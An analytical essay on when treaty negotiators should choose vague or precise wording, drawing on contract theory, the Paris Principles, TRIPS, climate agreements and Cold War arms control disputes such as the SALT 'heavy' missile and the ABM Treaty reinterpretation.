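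An exact rule takes more work to write than a vague standard, because someone has to work out the right answer in advance. A standard takes more work to apply, because people have to guess what a court would say and the court has to decide each case. A rule is therefore better when the same case recurs often. Suppose an exact definition takes 100 more hours to produce than a vague one and saves 5 hours each time the question comes up. It makes up for the extra work after 20 cases. A government should therefore set an exact limit for a chemical that thousands of factories discharge every day, but can leave a chemical that one factory used once to the courts.

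This explains some of states' choices. Armies hold manoeuvres every year, and the Helsinki negotiators set an exact threshold for them. No state has yet run a military programme on the Moon, so no one would have needed to apply a definition of "peaceful" there since 1967.

But Kaplow's argument relies on there being a court to apply the standard, and rival states usually lack one. Each time they apply a standard, they face a diplomatic quarrel instead of a hearing, so an exact definition can be worthwhile even if the question will come up only two or three times.

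Powerful states can also shape a standard before anyone defines it. Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser, writing with financial regulation in mind, find that agents who are large relative to their market choose their conduct strategically to influence the standard that emerges, which they cannot do with a fixed rule. The United States did something similar in orbit when it flew photographic satellites from 1960 and described them as peaceful, so that other governments had to reckon with an established practice. Kotowski and colleagues also find that standards are more attractive when agents who guess wrong can adjust cheaply. A state can easily start giving notice of smaller manoeuvres, but it is unlikely to scrap a missile system that it built on its own reading of a treaty. The parties therefore have good reason to settle definitions for expensive weapons before anyone starts building them.

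### Leaving out what could be proved

So far an open term has been a second choice, for negotiators who cannot agree, foresee or afford a precise one. Bernheim and Whinston (1998), in *Incomplete Contracts and Strategic Ambiguity*, argue that it is sometimes the best choice even when precision is free. If one part of a party's performance cannot be proved, they show, it is often optimal to leave other parts unspecified although those could be. (They call this "strategic ambiguity", but it is unrelated to the deterrence practice of that name.)

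Sanga (2017) tests the idea in a working paper, *Incomplete Contracts and Strategic Ambiguity*, and illustrates it with an example. Two parties have only one profitable exchange, in which the first does *a*, *b* and *c* and the second does *x*, *y* and *z*. No court can verify whether the second party has done *x*, so the fullest enforceable contract trades *abc* for *yz*, which is not profitable. The parties can still deal if they leave *a* out and sign a contract that trades *bc* for *yz*. The first party is then free to do *a* or not, and can use it to reward the second for doing *x*.

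Negotiators might leave a term undefined so that their state can respond to cheating it suspects but cannot prove. Suppose one state agrees to dismantle launchers, admit inspectors and stop secret work on a new warhead, while its rival agrees to close a base, remove a radar and lift sanctions. Inspectors can count launchers, but they cannot prove that the warhead work has stopped. If the treaty fixes a date for lifting sanctions, the second state must lift them then, even if its spies report that the work continues. If the treaty leaves the date open, the second state can wait.

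The argument depends on several conditions. The second state must be able to see roughly whether the design work has stopped, even if it cannot prove it, because otherwise it would not know whether to reward the first state. Spies often provide this information. In a single exchange, the parties must also act in sequence, and the two open promises must be strategic complements, meaning that each party has more reason to keep its promise when the other keeps its own. Sanga shows that when parties deal with each other repeatedly, an incomplete contract can help even if it would not in a single exchange, but only if the parties are moderately patient, because very patient parties would cooperate without a contract and very impatient ones would cheat under any contract.

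Sanga's evidence comes from employment contracts for executives at large American technology companies. California courts will not enforce a promise not to work for a competitor, while courts in most other states generally will. Such promises appeared in 26 percent of the California contracts and 85 percent of those elsewhere. When a California contract included one, the company almost always paid severance in instalments that it could stop if the executive joined a competitor, and the executive probably could not sue for the money. Elsewhere, the company typically paid a lump sum that a court would enforce. This is good evidence that well-advised parties leave out enforceable promises on purpose. It does not show that the executives kept their side of the bargain, and concern for its reputation with future recruits may restrain an employer more than anything restrains a great power.

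Treaties also lack a court to enforce their written terms. Chayes and Chayes suggest that the reaction to a breach can partly substitute for one. If the Soviet Union had built a missile defence when no treaty forbade it, they argue, the United States would have answered with a limited military or political move. Building the same system in breach of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty would have provoked hostility across the whole relationship. If they are right, a state that puts a promise in writing cannot withhold it without risking that wider hostility, so a state that wants to keep it available as a reward has a reason to leave it out.

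The result supports open discretion, which is different from constructive ambiguity. If the first state in the treaty above could read the text as promising an end to sanctions by spring, it would call the delay a breach, and the second state would have a dispute instead of leverage. The drafters should write explicitly that the second state decides when to end the sanctions.

### A worked example

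Negotiators who can't get everything they want have to weigh a better text that may fail against a weaker one that will probably pass. In an example with invented numbers, a precise text is worth 100 to a government and has a 30 percent chance of being signed. A vague text is worth 60 and has a 70 percent chance, but a later dispute over its meaning would lower its value by 50. Having no agreement is worth 0.

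The precise text has an expected value of 0.3 × 100 = 30. If *p* is the chance of a dispute after signing, the vague text has an expected value of 0.7 × (60 − 50*p*), or 42 − 35*p*. This is more than 30 only if *p* is below 12/35, or about 34 percent. The answer moves a good deal when one input changes and the rest stay the same:

| Change to the example | The vague text is the better bet if the chance of a dispute is below |
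|---|---|
| None | 34% |
| Precise text has a 20% chance of signature | 63% |
| Precise text has a 40% chance of signature | 6% |
| Vague text has a 60% chance of signature | 20% |
| Vague text is worth 80 | 74% |
| A dispute costs 25 | 69% |
| A dispute costs 100 | 17% |

The chance of getting the precise text signed matters most here. Once it reaches 42 percent, the vague text cannot be the better choice, even if it never causes a dispute. Negotiators estimate this chance while bargaining, when the other side has a strong incentive to exaggerate its objections. A government that gives up on precision early may therefore be making a serious mistake.

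The example favours precision because it assumes that a precise text never causes a dispute. The quarrel over "place in orbit" shows that this assumption is false. If a signed precise text also had a 20 percent chance of a dispute with a loss of 50, the limit for the vague text would rise from 34 to 43 percent.

The example also treats the chance of signature and the chance of a dispute separately. Under constructive ambiguity they tend to rise together, because a wider gap between the two readings makes it easier for both sides to sign and leaves them more to fight about later. This link is weaker when a text is vague because nobody could foresee the future. The inputs also differ between the parties. A stronger state, which expects to get its way in a dispute, will expect to lose less from one and so find vague wording more attractive than its weaker rival should.

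### False assurance or a first step

Critics of vague agreements object that the example leaves out what happens after the signing. The public and the legislature may believe the problem is solved and stop pressing for a better text. A government may also become less vigilant than it would have been without an agreement.

Precise agreements can give false assurance too. According to Chayes and Chayes, the parties to the Whaling Convention fully complied with its commission's quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high. Averch (1963), in *Strategic Ambiguity, Asymmetry and Arms Control*, written for the RAND Corporation, warned that the Soviet Union could comply with a well-inspected agreement while still seeking superiority, for example by giving up weapons that its newer ones had made superfluous. Still, observers can compare an exact quota with the number of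 whales. With a vague duty, they may have nothing definite to compare, so the false assurance can last longer.

Chayes and Chayes argue that a looser agreement, which critics often dismiss as the lowest common denominator, may be the start of "increasingly serious and concerted attention to the problem". In their view, governments learn what their interests are partly by negotiating, and they keep learning after they sign. The ozone treaties are the best example. The Vienna Convention of 1985 was binding, but Abbott and colleagues describe most of its commitments as general and even hortatory. In 1987 the Montreal Protocol added precise, detailed rules, and the parties later created a procedure for dealing with states that break them.

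The ozone case is only one success, and favourable circumstances contributed to it. Scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica two months after governments adopted the Vienna Convention, and that discovery would have increased the pressure for exact limits whatever the convention had contained. The states concerned were also not trying to hide military programmes from each other. Abbott and colleagues see international rules becoming firmer in many areas, but they take no position on whether that is the general trend. Legalization seems to have stayed about the same in the whaling regime, and it decreased in monetary affairs when governments gave up fixed exchange rates.

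Suppose, in the worked example, that governments that sign nothing now have a 20 percent chance of agreeing on the precise text later, and that signing the vague text destroys this chance. The precise option is then worth 30 + 0.7 × 20 = 44. The vague option is worth 48 − 35*p*, where *p* is the chance of a dispute. This figure includes the chance of a later precise agreement only for cases where the vague text is not signed. The vague text is then the better choice only if the chance of a dispute is below about 11 percent. If those who sign the vague text have a 20 percent chance of turning it into the precise one, for a gain of 40, the limit rises to about 27 percent. Negotiators can make that change more likely by writing a date for the next round of talks, or a procedure for adopting definitions, into the vague text.

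## How states behave under vague and firm wording

The worked example used an invented value for a vague text. The text's real value depends on what governments do after they sign it, and there is little good evidence on that.

### The selection problem

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows why the effect of wording is hard to measure. Nearly all states without nuclear weapons have accepted the inspections it firmly requires, while the nuclear powers have not ended the arms race "at an early date", a phrase that sets no deadline. But they would have refused a firm deadline and might well have broken one, so their reluctance to end the arms race could explain both the vague wording and their failure to act.

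Linos and Pegram (2016), in *The Language of Compromise in International Agreements*, write that states generally save flexible wording for provisions they expect to find burdensome and use firm wording for those that require little change. A survey of many treaties could therefore show that firm wording greatly improves compliance even if it has no effect. Suppose that governments keep 90 percent of their easy promises and 30 percent of their hard ones, however they are worded. If drafters put 80 of 100 easy promises and 20 of 100 hard ones in firm terms, governments will keep 78 percent of the firm promises and 42 percent of the flexible ones, entirely because of which promises the drafters chose to word firmly.

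### An agreement drafted in three days

A fair test of whether wording affects state behavior needs an agreement whose drafters chose firm or flexible wording for each provision without regard to how hard it was to carry out. Linos and Pegram came close to finding one in the Paris Principles of 1991, the UN standards for national human rights institutions, which are public bodies that investigate abuses and advise on legislation.

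The UN called a three-day workshop in Paris to get existing institutions to cooperate, and few people expected it to produce a document. Fifty people from 35 countries came, only a few of them representing governments. Four participants, from the Australian, French, Mexican and Philippine institutions, wrote a text privately. It appeared on the last day, and the meeting adopted it without debate. In December 1993 the UN General Assembly endorsed it unchanged and without a vote. Observers suspect that many delegations did not know what they were endorsing.

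The Paris Principles mostly use "shall" for the features they recommend firmly and "may" for the rest. The drafters' ignorance of some kinds of institution explains much of this division. Latin American ombudsmen, officials who investigate citizens' complaints against the state, were badly under-represented in Paris, so powers typical of their offices became optional or were left out.

Linos and Pegram recorded whether the founding rules of institutions in 107 countries contained each of 22 safeguards. The Principles recommend eight of these firmly and nine flexibly, and do not mention the other five. To check whether the firmly recommended safeguards were simply easier to adopt, Linos and Pegram looked at institutions that already existed in 1991. These had on average 63 percent of the safeguards that became firm and 64 percent of those that became flexible. The minutes show that the two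 sets of safeguards were about equally controversial at the meeting. Experts surveyed later rated the two sets equally hard to implement and the firm set slightly more important, though the Principles may have influenced their opinions by then.

Countries that set up an institution after the meeting were more likely to include a feature if the Principles firmly recommended it (a probability of 0.74) than if they did not mention it (0.55). Flexibly recommended features were no more likely to be included than unmentioned ones. The gap between firm recommendation and no mention was widest in authoritarian states, where the probability rose from 0.42 to 0.81, compared with a rise from 0.60 to 0.73 in democracies.

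Linos and Pegram also compared these institutions with the ones that countries had set up before the meeting:

| Type of state and wording | Probability of including a feature, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Democracies, firm | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| Democracies, flexible | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Authoritarian states, firm | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Authoritarian states, flexible | 0.64 | 0.44 |

Their explanation for the last row is that authoritarian governments wanted credit for meeting the standard but feared a strong watchdog, so they provided the features a critic could check against the text and did less on the rest. A network of national institutions gave an "A" grade to institutions with all the firmly worded features. The grade brought only status and speaking rights in some UN bodies, but this seems to have been enough of an incentive.

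Linos and Pegram call the before-and-after comparison tentative because it compares different countries. It also covers only 30 authoritarian states, about nine of which had an institution before the meeting. Features the Principles left out became rarer in these states too, though not by a statistically significant amount. The evidence that flexible wording achieved nothing is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it did harm.

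A government can cite optional wording to justify leaving a power out. The Paris Principles make it optional for national human rights institutions to receive complaints. When Chile created its institution in 2009, the minister in charge argued that, under the Principles, this power was "not indispensable". The UN's regional human rights representative objected that Chile's would be the only such institution in Latin America without it, but Chile still left it out. *What Works in Human Rights Institutions?* (Linos and Pegram, 2017) later found that handling complaints is particularly useful because it helps an institution build broad support.

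Firm wording may also have discouraged some countries. Linos and Pegram looked at a dozen countries that lacked an active institution but would have been expected to have one. In most cases the obstacle was something like civil war or a brutal dictatorship, not the wording. But they found tentative evidence that China, Iran and Pakistan might have acted sooner if the firm recommendations had been softer.

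The study is better evidence about optional provisions than about vague ones. Linos and Pegram count vague terms, options and caveats all as flexible wording, but the flexible items in the Paris Principles mostly depend on the word "may", which is clear. A government that declines an option does not breach the Principles. But if a treaty required states to destroy "substantial quantities" of a chemical, to use Linos and Pegram's example, a state that destroyed none would clearly be in breach. Vague duties should therefore have somewhat more effect than the options in the Principles did, although nobody has shown this with a comparable test.

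### Undefined terms in the WTO's patent rules

A government can also define an undefined term for itself. This happened under TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on patents and other intellectual property, which took effect in 1995. TRIPS obliges members to protect patents for twenty years. Article 8 states that they may need "appropriate measures" against the abuse of patents, and Article 30 allows exceptions that do not "unreasonably" conflict with a patent's normal exploitation. The agreement defines neither term. The United States wanted stronger protection than developing countries did and would not leave intellectual property out of the trade round.

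The meaning of these terms soon became urgent. In early 2001 the most common HIV drugs cost between $10,000 and $15,000 a year per patient. A government can get a cheaper version by issuing a compulsory licence, which allows someone to make a patented product without the owner's consent. Argentina's law treated anti-competitive conduct by the patent owner as an abuse that could justify such a licence. Brazil's law added the owner's failure to exploit the patent as another ground. In June 2000 the United States began WTO disputes against both countries, and the parties settled them before a panel ruled.

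WTO members had left some terms of the TRIPS agreement open because they disagreed about them. A ruling would have fixed what those terms meant, so each side risked losing by it. In November 2001 the members instead declared at Doha that TRIPS should not prevent them from protecting public health, and that each was free to choose its grounds for compulsory licences.

National laws then diverged according to local needs. Between 2000 and 2012, democracies where few patients could get HIV drugs tended to be quicker to name the public interest as a ground for licences. Countries that relied heavily on foreign drug companies tended to be quicker to allow licences for patents that the owners were not using. These correlations in the timing of legislation show that governments interpret an open term according to what their voters and industries want. They cannot show whether the same governments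 would have obeyed an exact rule, because there is no precise version of TRIPS for comparison.

TRIPS is a fairly favourable case for constructive ambiguity. The agreement survived, and poorer countries gained legal cover for cheaper medicines. But its open terms did not settle the dispute over vaccine patents during the COVID-19 pandemic, and members argued at length before adopting a specific waiver in June 2022.

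### Who joins environmental agreements, and what they do

In an article for Good Authority, a political science website, Linos and Pegram applied their findings to the 2015 Paris climate agreement. Its provisions on cutting emissions in the long term are firm, while countries are to plan for adapting to a warmer climate "as appropriate". They forecast that governments might concentrate on cutting emissions at the expense of adaptation. Climate agreements also raise the question of which countries join in the first place.

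Many researchers expect precise obligations to discourage countries from ratifying treaties. In *Agree to Disagree?*, Kassab and Zaki (2020) cite a study of 211 global environmental treaties by Bernauer and colleagues, which found that treaties with more precise obligations had fewer ratifications. Clauses on monitoring and enforcement made no difference, perhaps because governments did not take them seriously.

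Kassab and Zaki doubt that precision always has this effect. In their model, countries negotiate over how precise an agreement should be. Each knows its own institutional capacity, meaning how much pollution it can cut for a given effort, but not that of the others. Once the text is fixed, a government weighs the policy its voters would choose against the embarrassment of falling short of the agreement. For a country of average capacity, the result is

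policy = (1 − *γ*) × (what it would do alone) + *γ* × (what full cooperation requires), where *γ* = *ar*/(1 + *ar*).

Here *a* is the precision of the text, from 0 to 1, and *r* is how much the government cares about its reputation abroad compared with opinion at home. Suppose a country would make an effort of 10 on its own and cooperation requires 50. Under a completely vague text (*a* = 0), its effort stays at 10. Under a perfectly precise one (*a* = 1), its effort rises to 30 if *r* is 1, 42 if *r* is 4, and 18 if *r* is 0.25. Precision therefore has little effect on a government that cares little about its reputation abroad.

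Precise wording can attract members in this model because the cooperative standard rises with the number of countries that join. A capable country may join to raise the standard for everyone, but this is worth doing only if the wording is precise enough to hold the others to it. The journal version, *Agree to disagree?* (Kassab and Zaki, 2025), concludes that precision deters countries only when capacities are very uneven or many negotiating states have little capacity. When most have moderate or high capacity, precision leads more of them to join.

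Their test covers five agreements: the Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol on ozone, the UN climate convention of 1992, the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement. They report that countries are more likely to ratify when others have done so, that vagueness makes ratification less likely, and that vague agreements are associated with higher carbon dioxide emissions.

The theory is more convincing than the test. In the 2020 version, Kassab and Zaki give a country an agreement's vagueness score if it ratified the agreement and zero if it did not. They then use this score to explain ratification, so part of the result follows from how the score is calculated. The link between vagueness and emissions is statistically significant in only one of the two specifications that include vagueness, and two of the five agreements were written to protect the ozone layer, not to cut carbon dioxide. Final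 membership also differs little, because every UN member has joined both the vague Vienna Convention and the precise Montreal Protocol.

### Measuring precision from the text

All of this work depends on scoring how precise a text is. The most common method is to have people read the text and judge, but they can disagree. Abbott and colleagues rated the European Union's law as highly precise, while other scholars have described the Union as deliberately imprecise. Linos and Pegram reduced the problem by sorting individual provisions according to simple rules, and a second scholar who repeated the exercise classified 21 of the 22 safeguards the same way.

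Kassab and Zaki score each agreement from 0 to 2 on six criteria, such as whether it sets numerical targets. By their table, Kyoto and Montreal each get 10 out of 12, Paris 5, and the other two 4. But the criteria include sanctions for non-compliance and incentives for developing countries. A treaty could be perfectly clear with weak sanctions or none, so the index partly measures how demanding or generous an agreement is, as well as how precise it is.

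A newer method uses a computer to measure vagueness as the share of sentences that contain at least one word from a list of 54. The list consists of seven words that scholars have identified as signs of imprecision ("appropriate", "reasonable", "critical", "necessary", "essential", "substantial" and "adequate") and their synonyms. Anyone can repeat the calculation, and it works on thousands of pages. Across the founding treaties of 76 international organizations, the average score is 9.3 percent. Treaties between states of very unequal power tend to score higher, as do those that give the organization more authority. The number of member states makes no difference.

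However, the method misses most of the terms that have caused trouble between rivals. "Peaceful purposes", "place in orbit", "manufacture" and "territories occupied" contain none of the seven words. The developers also left out "good faith", which appears in the disarmament article of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because they wanted only words that states habitually use to leave themselves more room for interpretation. The method would flag the sentence about equipment "necessary for peaceful exploration" in the Outer Space Treaty's Moon clause, but only because of the word "necessary".

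The scores can also mislead about whole agreements. The short declaration that founded the Association of Southeast Asian Nations in 1967 scores zero, or perfectly precise, although it mostly sets out general aims. The Helsinki Final Act scores as the vaguest of the 76, at over 23 percent, yet it contains the exact threshold of 25,000 troops. The calculation leaves out annexes and protocols, where arms control negotiators often put definitions and inspection procedures. Counting vague words may be useful for comparing hundreds of trade treaties, but it would be a poor way to predict whether two rivals will quarrel over one clause.

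### Rivals with secret programmes

None of these agreements restricts military activity between rivals. The nearest case is the water agreement between Israel and Jordan. *Ambiguity in Transboundary Environmental Dispute Resolution* (Fischhendler, 2008) examined it and argued that research on shared resources had overlooked the role of ambiguity. The two countries' 1994 peace treaty committed them to cooperate in finding more drinking water for Jordan but did not settle who would pay. Unlike rivals in a dispute over a hidden laboratory, however, both governments can see how much water arrives.

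The tendency to concentrate on what others can check probably carries over to agreements between rivals. Linos and Pegram expect that, under an arms control agreement, states with many hostile neighbours would have the strongest incentive to focus on the firm provisions and perhaps cut back on disarmament elsewhere. If an agreement caps launchers at an exact number and asks for "restraint" in warhead design, each side has a reason to move its engineers from launchers to warheads. Its rival would have trouble proving a breach of the restraint clause, and the cheating state would gain more than a government gains from a weak human rights commission.

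Flexible wording had no effect in the Paris Principles, but it is more likely to have some effect in military agreements between rivals. Foreign governments lose little when another state denies its citizens a complaints office. A rival that sees a state approach a vague military limit can retaliate by doing the same, and fear of this may restrain a cautious government. Linos and Pegram point out that this kind of reciprocity is largely missing from human rights, and say their finding about flexible wording may not hold for agreements that states negotiated more carefully.

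Firm wording should not bring a benefit of the same size for secret programmes. Anyone can compare the law that creates a human rights institution with the Paris Principles and see what is missing, but nobody can check a hidden weapon against a ban, however exact the ban is. Kassab and Zaki's formula gives a rough idea of the difference if *r*, the weight on reputation, is multiplied by the chance that others find out. In the example above, a government with an *r* of 4 made an effort of 42 under a perfectly precise text. With a 10 percent chance of discovery, its effort drops to about 21, and no change in wording can raise it further. Firm wording would still help after a discovery, because the state could no longer claim that it had read the text differently.

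TRIPS is probably the worst guide to agreements that restrict secret weapons programmes. Argentina and Brazil published their readings of the agreement in national laws, so the United States could object while the stakes were still small and the laws easy to change. A state with a secret programme acts on its reading without announcing it. Its rival may learn of the disagreement only years later, from intelligence reports, when the weapon exists and each side has reason to think the other signed in bad faith.

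## How unclear terms led to accusations of cheating

Accusations of cheating under an unclear term tend to develop in the same way. Two governments sign the agreement, and each adopts its own reading of the term, often without telling the other. Later, one government's intelligence services observe the other building or testing something that breaches the agreement on the observer's reading but complies on the builder's. The observer alleges a breach and the builder denies it, and they have no agreed test, such as a weight or a speed, to settle the question. The dispute continues until they negotiate a definition, one side gives way or the agreement ends.

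An ambiguous term can also go unchallenged for decades. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020) describes how the United States loosened the first two articles of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty so that they would not prohibit NATO's nuclear sharing, in which allied crews train to deliver American weapons in wartime. The Soviet Union knew about the arrangement and stopped pressing for an explicit ban in late 1966. In the 2010s, after relations with the West had collapsed, Russia began to claim that nuclear sharing broke the treaty. Neither the wording nor the practice had changed, so the new accusation must have been mostly political.

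A rough test of how much each dispute came from the wording is whether the two sides would still have quarrelled if the drafters had defined the term exactly.

### The "heavy" missile

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the *Interim Agreement*, a product of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), in Moscow on 26 May 1972. It barred both sides for five years from starting to build new fixed launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles. Article II also forbade them to convert launchers for light missiles into launchers for heavy ones, but the agreement does not define "heavy". The Soviet Union had a very large missile, the SS-9, which could threaten American missiles in their silos, and the United States did not want anything similar in the silos of the smaller and more numerous SS-11.

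On the day of signing, the American delegation said it regretted that the Soviet side had refused to agree on a common definition of a heavy missile. It added that the United States would consider a missile heavy if its volume was "significantly greater" than that of the largest light missile then in service. A State Department report of July 1979, reprinted in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), records that the Soviet delegation thought a definition unnecessary and made clear that it did not agree with the American statement.

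The same negotiators did define "significantly" for another rule, that neither side would significantly increase the dimensions of its silos. The chief American negotiator, Gerard Smith, said that this meant no more than 10 to 15 percent, and his Soviet counterpart, Vladimir Semenov, replied that this corresponded to the Soviet understanding. The limit still left room for larger increases in volume. A silo that becomes 15 percent wider gains 32 percent in volume (1.15² = 1.32), and one that also becomes 15 percent deeper gains 52 percent.

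The Soviet Union then began to deploy the SS-19, which weighed about twice as much as the SS-11 and carried six warheads. It was heavy by the American standard, and the United States raised the matter in early 1975. The State Department's report concedes that the missile did not violate the agreement. This seems right, because under the Vienna rules on treaty interpretation, a statement the other party rejected does not show what the parties agreed. The rejected American statement is good evidence that they had not agreed on what counted as heavy.

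Haste may have contributed to the lack of a definition. Arms Control Wonk's *Henry Kissinger's Mixed Record on Nuclear Arms Control* recounts that Kissinger settled the last technical points at the Moscow summit without the delegation's experts and under a deadline he had set himself in an election year. Hardt, in *The Prophet as Statesman*, traces Kissinger's distrust of bureaucracies back to his academic writing. But more time might not have produced a definition, since the Soviet Union was already developing the SS-19, which the American wording would have ruled out.

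The Soviet position changed once the missile was entering service. In *National Security Council Meeting on SALT Issues*, a paper for President Ford, Kissinger (1975) reported as a "breakthrough" that the Soviet side had agreed to define a heavy missile and had proposed to do so by gross weight. The Pentagon preferred throw-weight, roughly the weight of the warheads and the equipment that aims and releases them. Kissinger noted that gross weight was much easier to define. American papers attached to the *SALT Two Joint Draft Text* (1975) still listed the question as unresolved that November.

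The second agreement, the *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979), known as SALT II, defined a missile as heavy if its launch-weight or throw-weight was greater than that of the heaviest light missile either party had deployed on the date of signature. Agreed statements specified what each weight included. One common understanding sorted devices for releasing warheads by whether they could add more than 1,000 metres per second to a warhead's speed. The treaty also replaced the 10 to 15 percent rule for silos with a 32 percent limit on increases in volume, which is how much a silo's volume grows when it is made 15 percent wider.

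The SS-19 was the heaviest light missile in June 1979, so the definition made the missile that had caused the dispute the upper limit for light missiles. The United States got restrictions on anything larger, and the Soviet Union kept the missiles it had built. A state that deploys weapons first under an undefined term can benefit from the later definition, so its rival has a reason to insist on a definition early.

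The wording of SALT I accounts for much of this dispute. American satellites could watch the silos, and the two sides were arguing over what to call the missile, which an exact definition would have settled. But American critics had other complaints that no definition of "heavy" would have met. Kieninger (2016), in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, points out that SALT I gave the Soviet Union 1,607 land-based missiles to America's 1,054 and set no limit on the number of warheads per missile. Smith had warned in 1969 that leaving weapons out would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels". The Soviet Union began deploying missiles with multiple warheads in 1974 and was soon adding about 500 warheads a year. According to a Department of Defense history, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger believed the United States had to use the talks to correct its disadvantage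 in throw-weight. Critics such as Senator Henry Jackson would have attacked the bargain in any case, but the lack of an exact definition allowed some of them to describe a bad bargain as Soviet cheating.

### The Standing Consultative Commission

The two governments discussed the SS-19 in the Standing Consultative Commission. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, signed on the same day as the Interim Agreement, provided for the commission, and the governments set it up that December. Its first duty was to consider questions about compliance and "related situations which may be considered ambiguous". It also worked out procedures for dismantling weapons and could discuss amendments.

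Each side appointed a commissioner, a deputy and as many advisers as it liked to the commission. The two delegations met in Geneva, and the commissioners took turns presiding. The commission was not a court, and neither side could outvote the other. On the American side, intelligence and policy officials first studied the evidence, and the President decided whether to raise a question. The other side could then explain itself, supply information voluntarily, change its conduct or agree on a text. By adopting an agreed statement, the two sides fixed the meaning of a term without formally amending the treaty.

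The commission's proceedings were private unless both commissioners agreed to publish them. Sidney Graybeal, a former American commissioner, told the Senate committee in 1979 that privacy let the two sides discuss an ambiguous situation without outsiders immediately concluding that there had been a violation. He added that the rule did not let either commissioner veto what the American government could publish. Robert Buchheim, his successor, acknowledged that secrecy conflicted with the American preference for openness, but thought it had contributed substantially to the commission's success. Both men were defending their own work, though the record up to 1979 gives them some support.

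Some of the questions were about facts rather than unclear wording. In 1973 American intelligence noticed extra silos of a new design at Soviet missile sites. The silos would have broken the freeze if they held missile launchers, but the Soviet side said they were hardened launch-control posts. As more intelligence came in, the United States concluded that this was true, and it closed the matter in 1977. Both sides had agreed all along on what a launcher was, but the United States could not at first tell what the silos contained.

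A dispute about a radar on the Kamchatka Peninsula came from a gap in the text of the ABM Treaty, which let each side keep missile defence equipment at its "current" test ranges but did not list them. Shortly before the signing, the Americans handed over a list that omitted Kamchatka, and the Soviet delegation neither confirmed nor corrected it. In October 1975 a new radar appeared there, which the United States identified as a missile defence radar. The Soviet Union answered that the range had existed in 1972, and an older radar on the site made this plausible. The two sides agreed that Kamchatka was a test range and that the Soviet Union had only one other, and they settled how either side could establish more. A list that both sides had initialled in 1972 would have avoided the dispute.

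The Soviet Union had complaints too, and Graybeal considered one of them legitimate. Both 1972 agreements banned deliberate concealment that impeded the other side's monitoring. From 1973 the United States put prefabricated shelters of about 2,700 square feet over its Minuteman missile silos during construction work, to keep out the weather. The Soviet side said this could count as deliberate concealment. The United States denied any such purpose but cut the shelters by almost half in 1977, and later said it was prepared to give them up. As with whaling for "scientific research", the disagreement was about purpose, which satellites could not observe, so the two sides discussed the size of the shelters instead.

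The Standing Consultative Commission worked while both governments wanted SALT II. Its rules and powers stayed the same, but Everard describes in *Arms Control Discourse* how the Reagan administration played it down between 1981 and 1985, while press allegations of Soviet cheating made useful discussion there harder.

### Testing "in an ABM mode"

The ABM Treaty restricted defences against long-range missiles, so that each side would remain open to retaliation if it attacked first. Defences against aircraft were still legal, and the drafters worried that a state might turn them into missile defences. Article VI therefore forbade the parties to give non-ABM missiles, launchers and radars the ability to counter strategic ballistic missiles, or to test them "in an ABM mode", a phrase it did not explain.

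In April 1972 the United States said that, by its own reading, a radar had been tested in an anti-ballistic missile (ABM) mode if, for example, it took measurements of a cooperating target re-entering the atmosphere. Radars used for range safety or instrumentation were exempt. In 1973 and 1974 American intelligence concluded that the Soviet Union had probably used the radar of its SA-5 air defence system to track ballistic missiles. The SA-5 was widely deployed, so a successful upgrade could have given the Soviet Union the beginnings of a national missile defence.

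The Soviet side replied that it had not tested any air defence radar in an ABM mode, and that the treaty did not limit radars used for safety or instrumentation. A radar tracking a warhead could be collecting data for an illegal defence or recording how the missile had performed. The 1979 report called the activity ambiguous and said that a real upgrade would have needed far more testing and visible changes to the rest of the system. The tracking stopped soon after the United States raised the matter. In 1978 the commission adopted an agreed statement on what testing in an ABM mode meant, and in 1985 a common understanding restricted the use of air defence equipment at a test range during missile defence tests.

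The wording caused most of this quarrel, and the parties could fix the wording because little was at stake. The Soviet Union only had to switch off a radar, whereas satisfying the American reading of "heavy" would have required it to scrap or redesign a whole class of missiles.

### The broad reading of 1985 and the numbers of 1997

The next dispute about the ABM Treaty began when the United States reinterpreted it. In 1983 President Reagan started the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme on missile defence that included lasers and other weapons in space. Article V of the treaty forbade the parties to develop, test or deploy ABM systems based in space. In October 1985 Reagan's national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said on television that the treaty allowed the development and testing of systems based on new physical principles.

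Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, worked out the argument for this broad reading. It starts from Article II, which defines an ABM system as one that counters strategic ballistic missiles, "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars. If the definition includes only those three components, the ban in Article V does not cover a laser. A separate agreed statement of 1972 provided that the parties would discuss limits on systems based on "other physical principles". Its stated purpose was to enforce the rules on deployment. On the broad reading, a state could develop and test a laser in space as long as it did not deploy one.

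Defenders of the narrow reading answered that the word "currently" made the three components only examples of what such a system contained in 1972. The definition depends on what the system does, so the ban on space-based systems covers lasers as well, and the agreed statement concerns only the fixed, land-based systems that Article V does not ban. The narrow reading is better. American officials had explained the treaty to the Senate that way in 1972, and both parties had acted on that reading for thirteen years.

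The Soviet Union rejected the broad reading, and so did most of the Americans who had negotiated the treaty. Secretary of State George Shultz said within days that the broad reading was justified but that the United States would keep to the narrow one. Senator Sam Nunn published a long rebuttal in 1987, Congress restricted money for tests that the narrow reading forbade, and the Clinton administration formally returned to that reading in 1993. The encyclopedia entry *SALT Treaties* calls the episode an "ill-conceived attempt" at unilateral reinterpretation.

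The drafters deserve a little of the blame, since they could have left out "currently". But nobody in the American government saw the word as a problem until it might obstruct a programme. *The Purposes of Arms Control* argues that the Nixon administration won support for the treaty by bringing together people who wanted disarmament, stability or American advantage. Officials who valued arms control mainly for advantage had less reason to accept the narrow reading once missile defence looked like an American strength.

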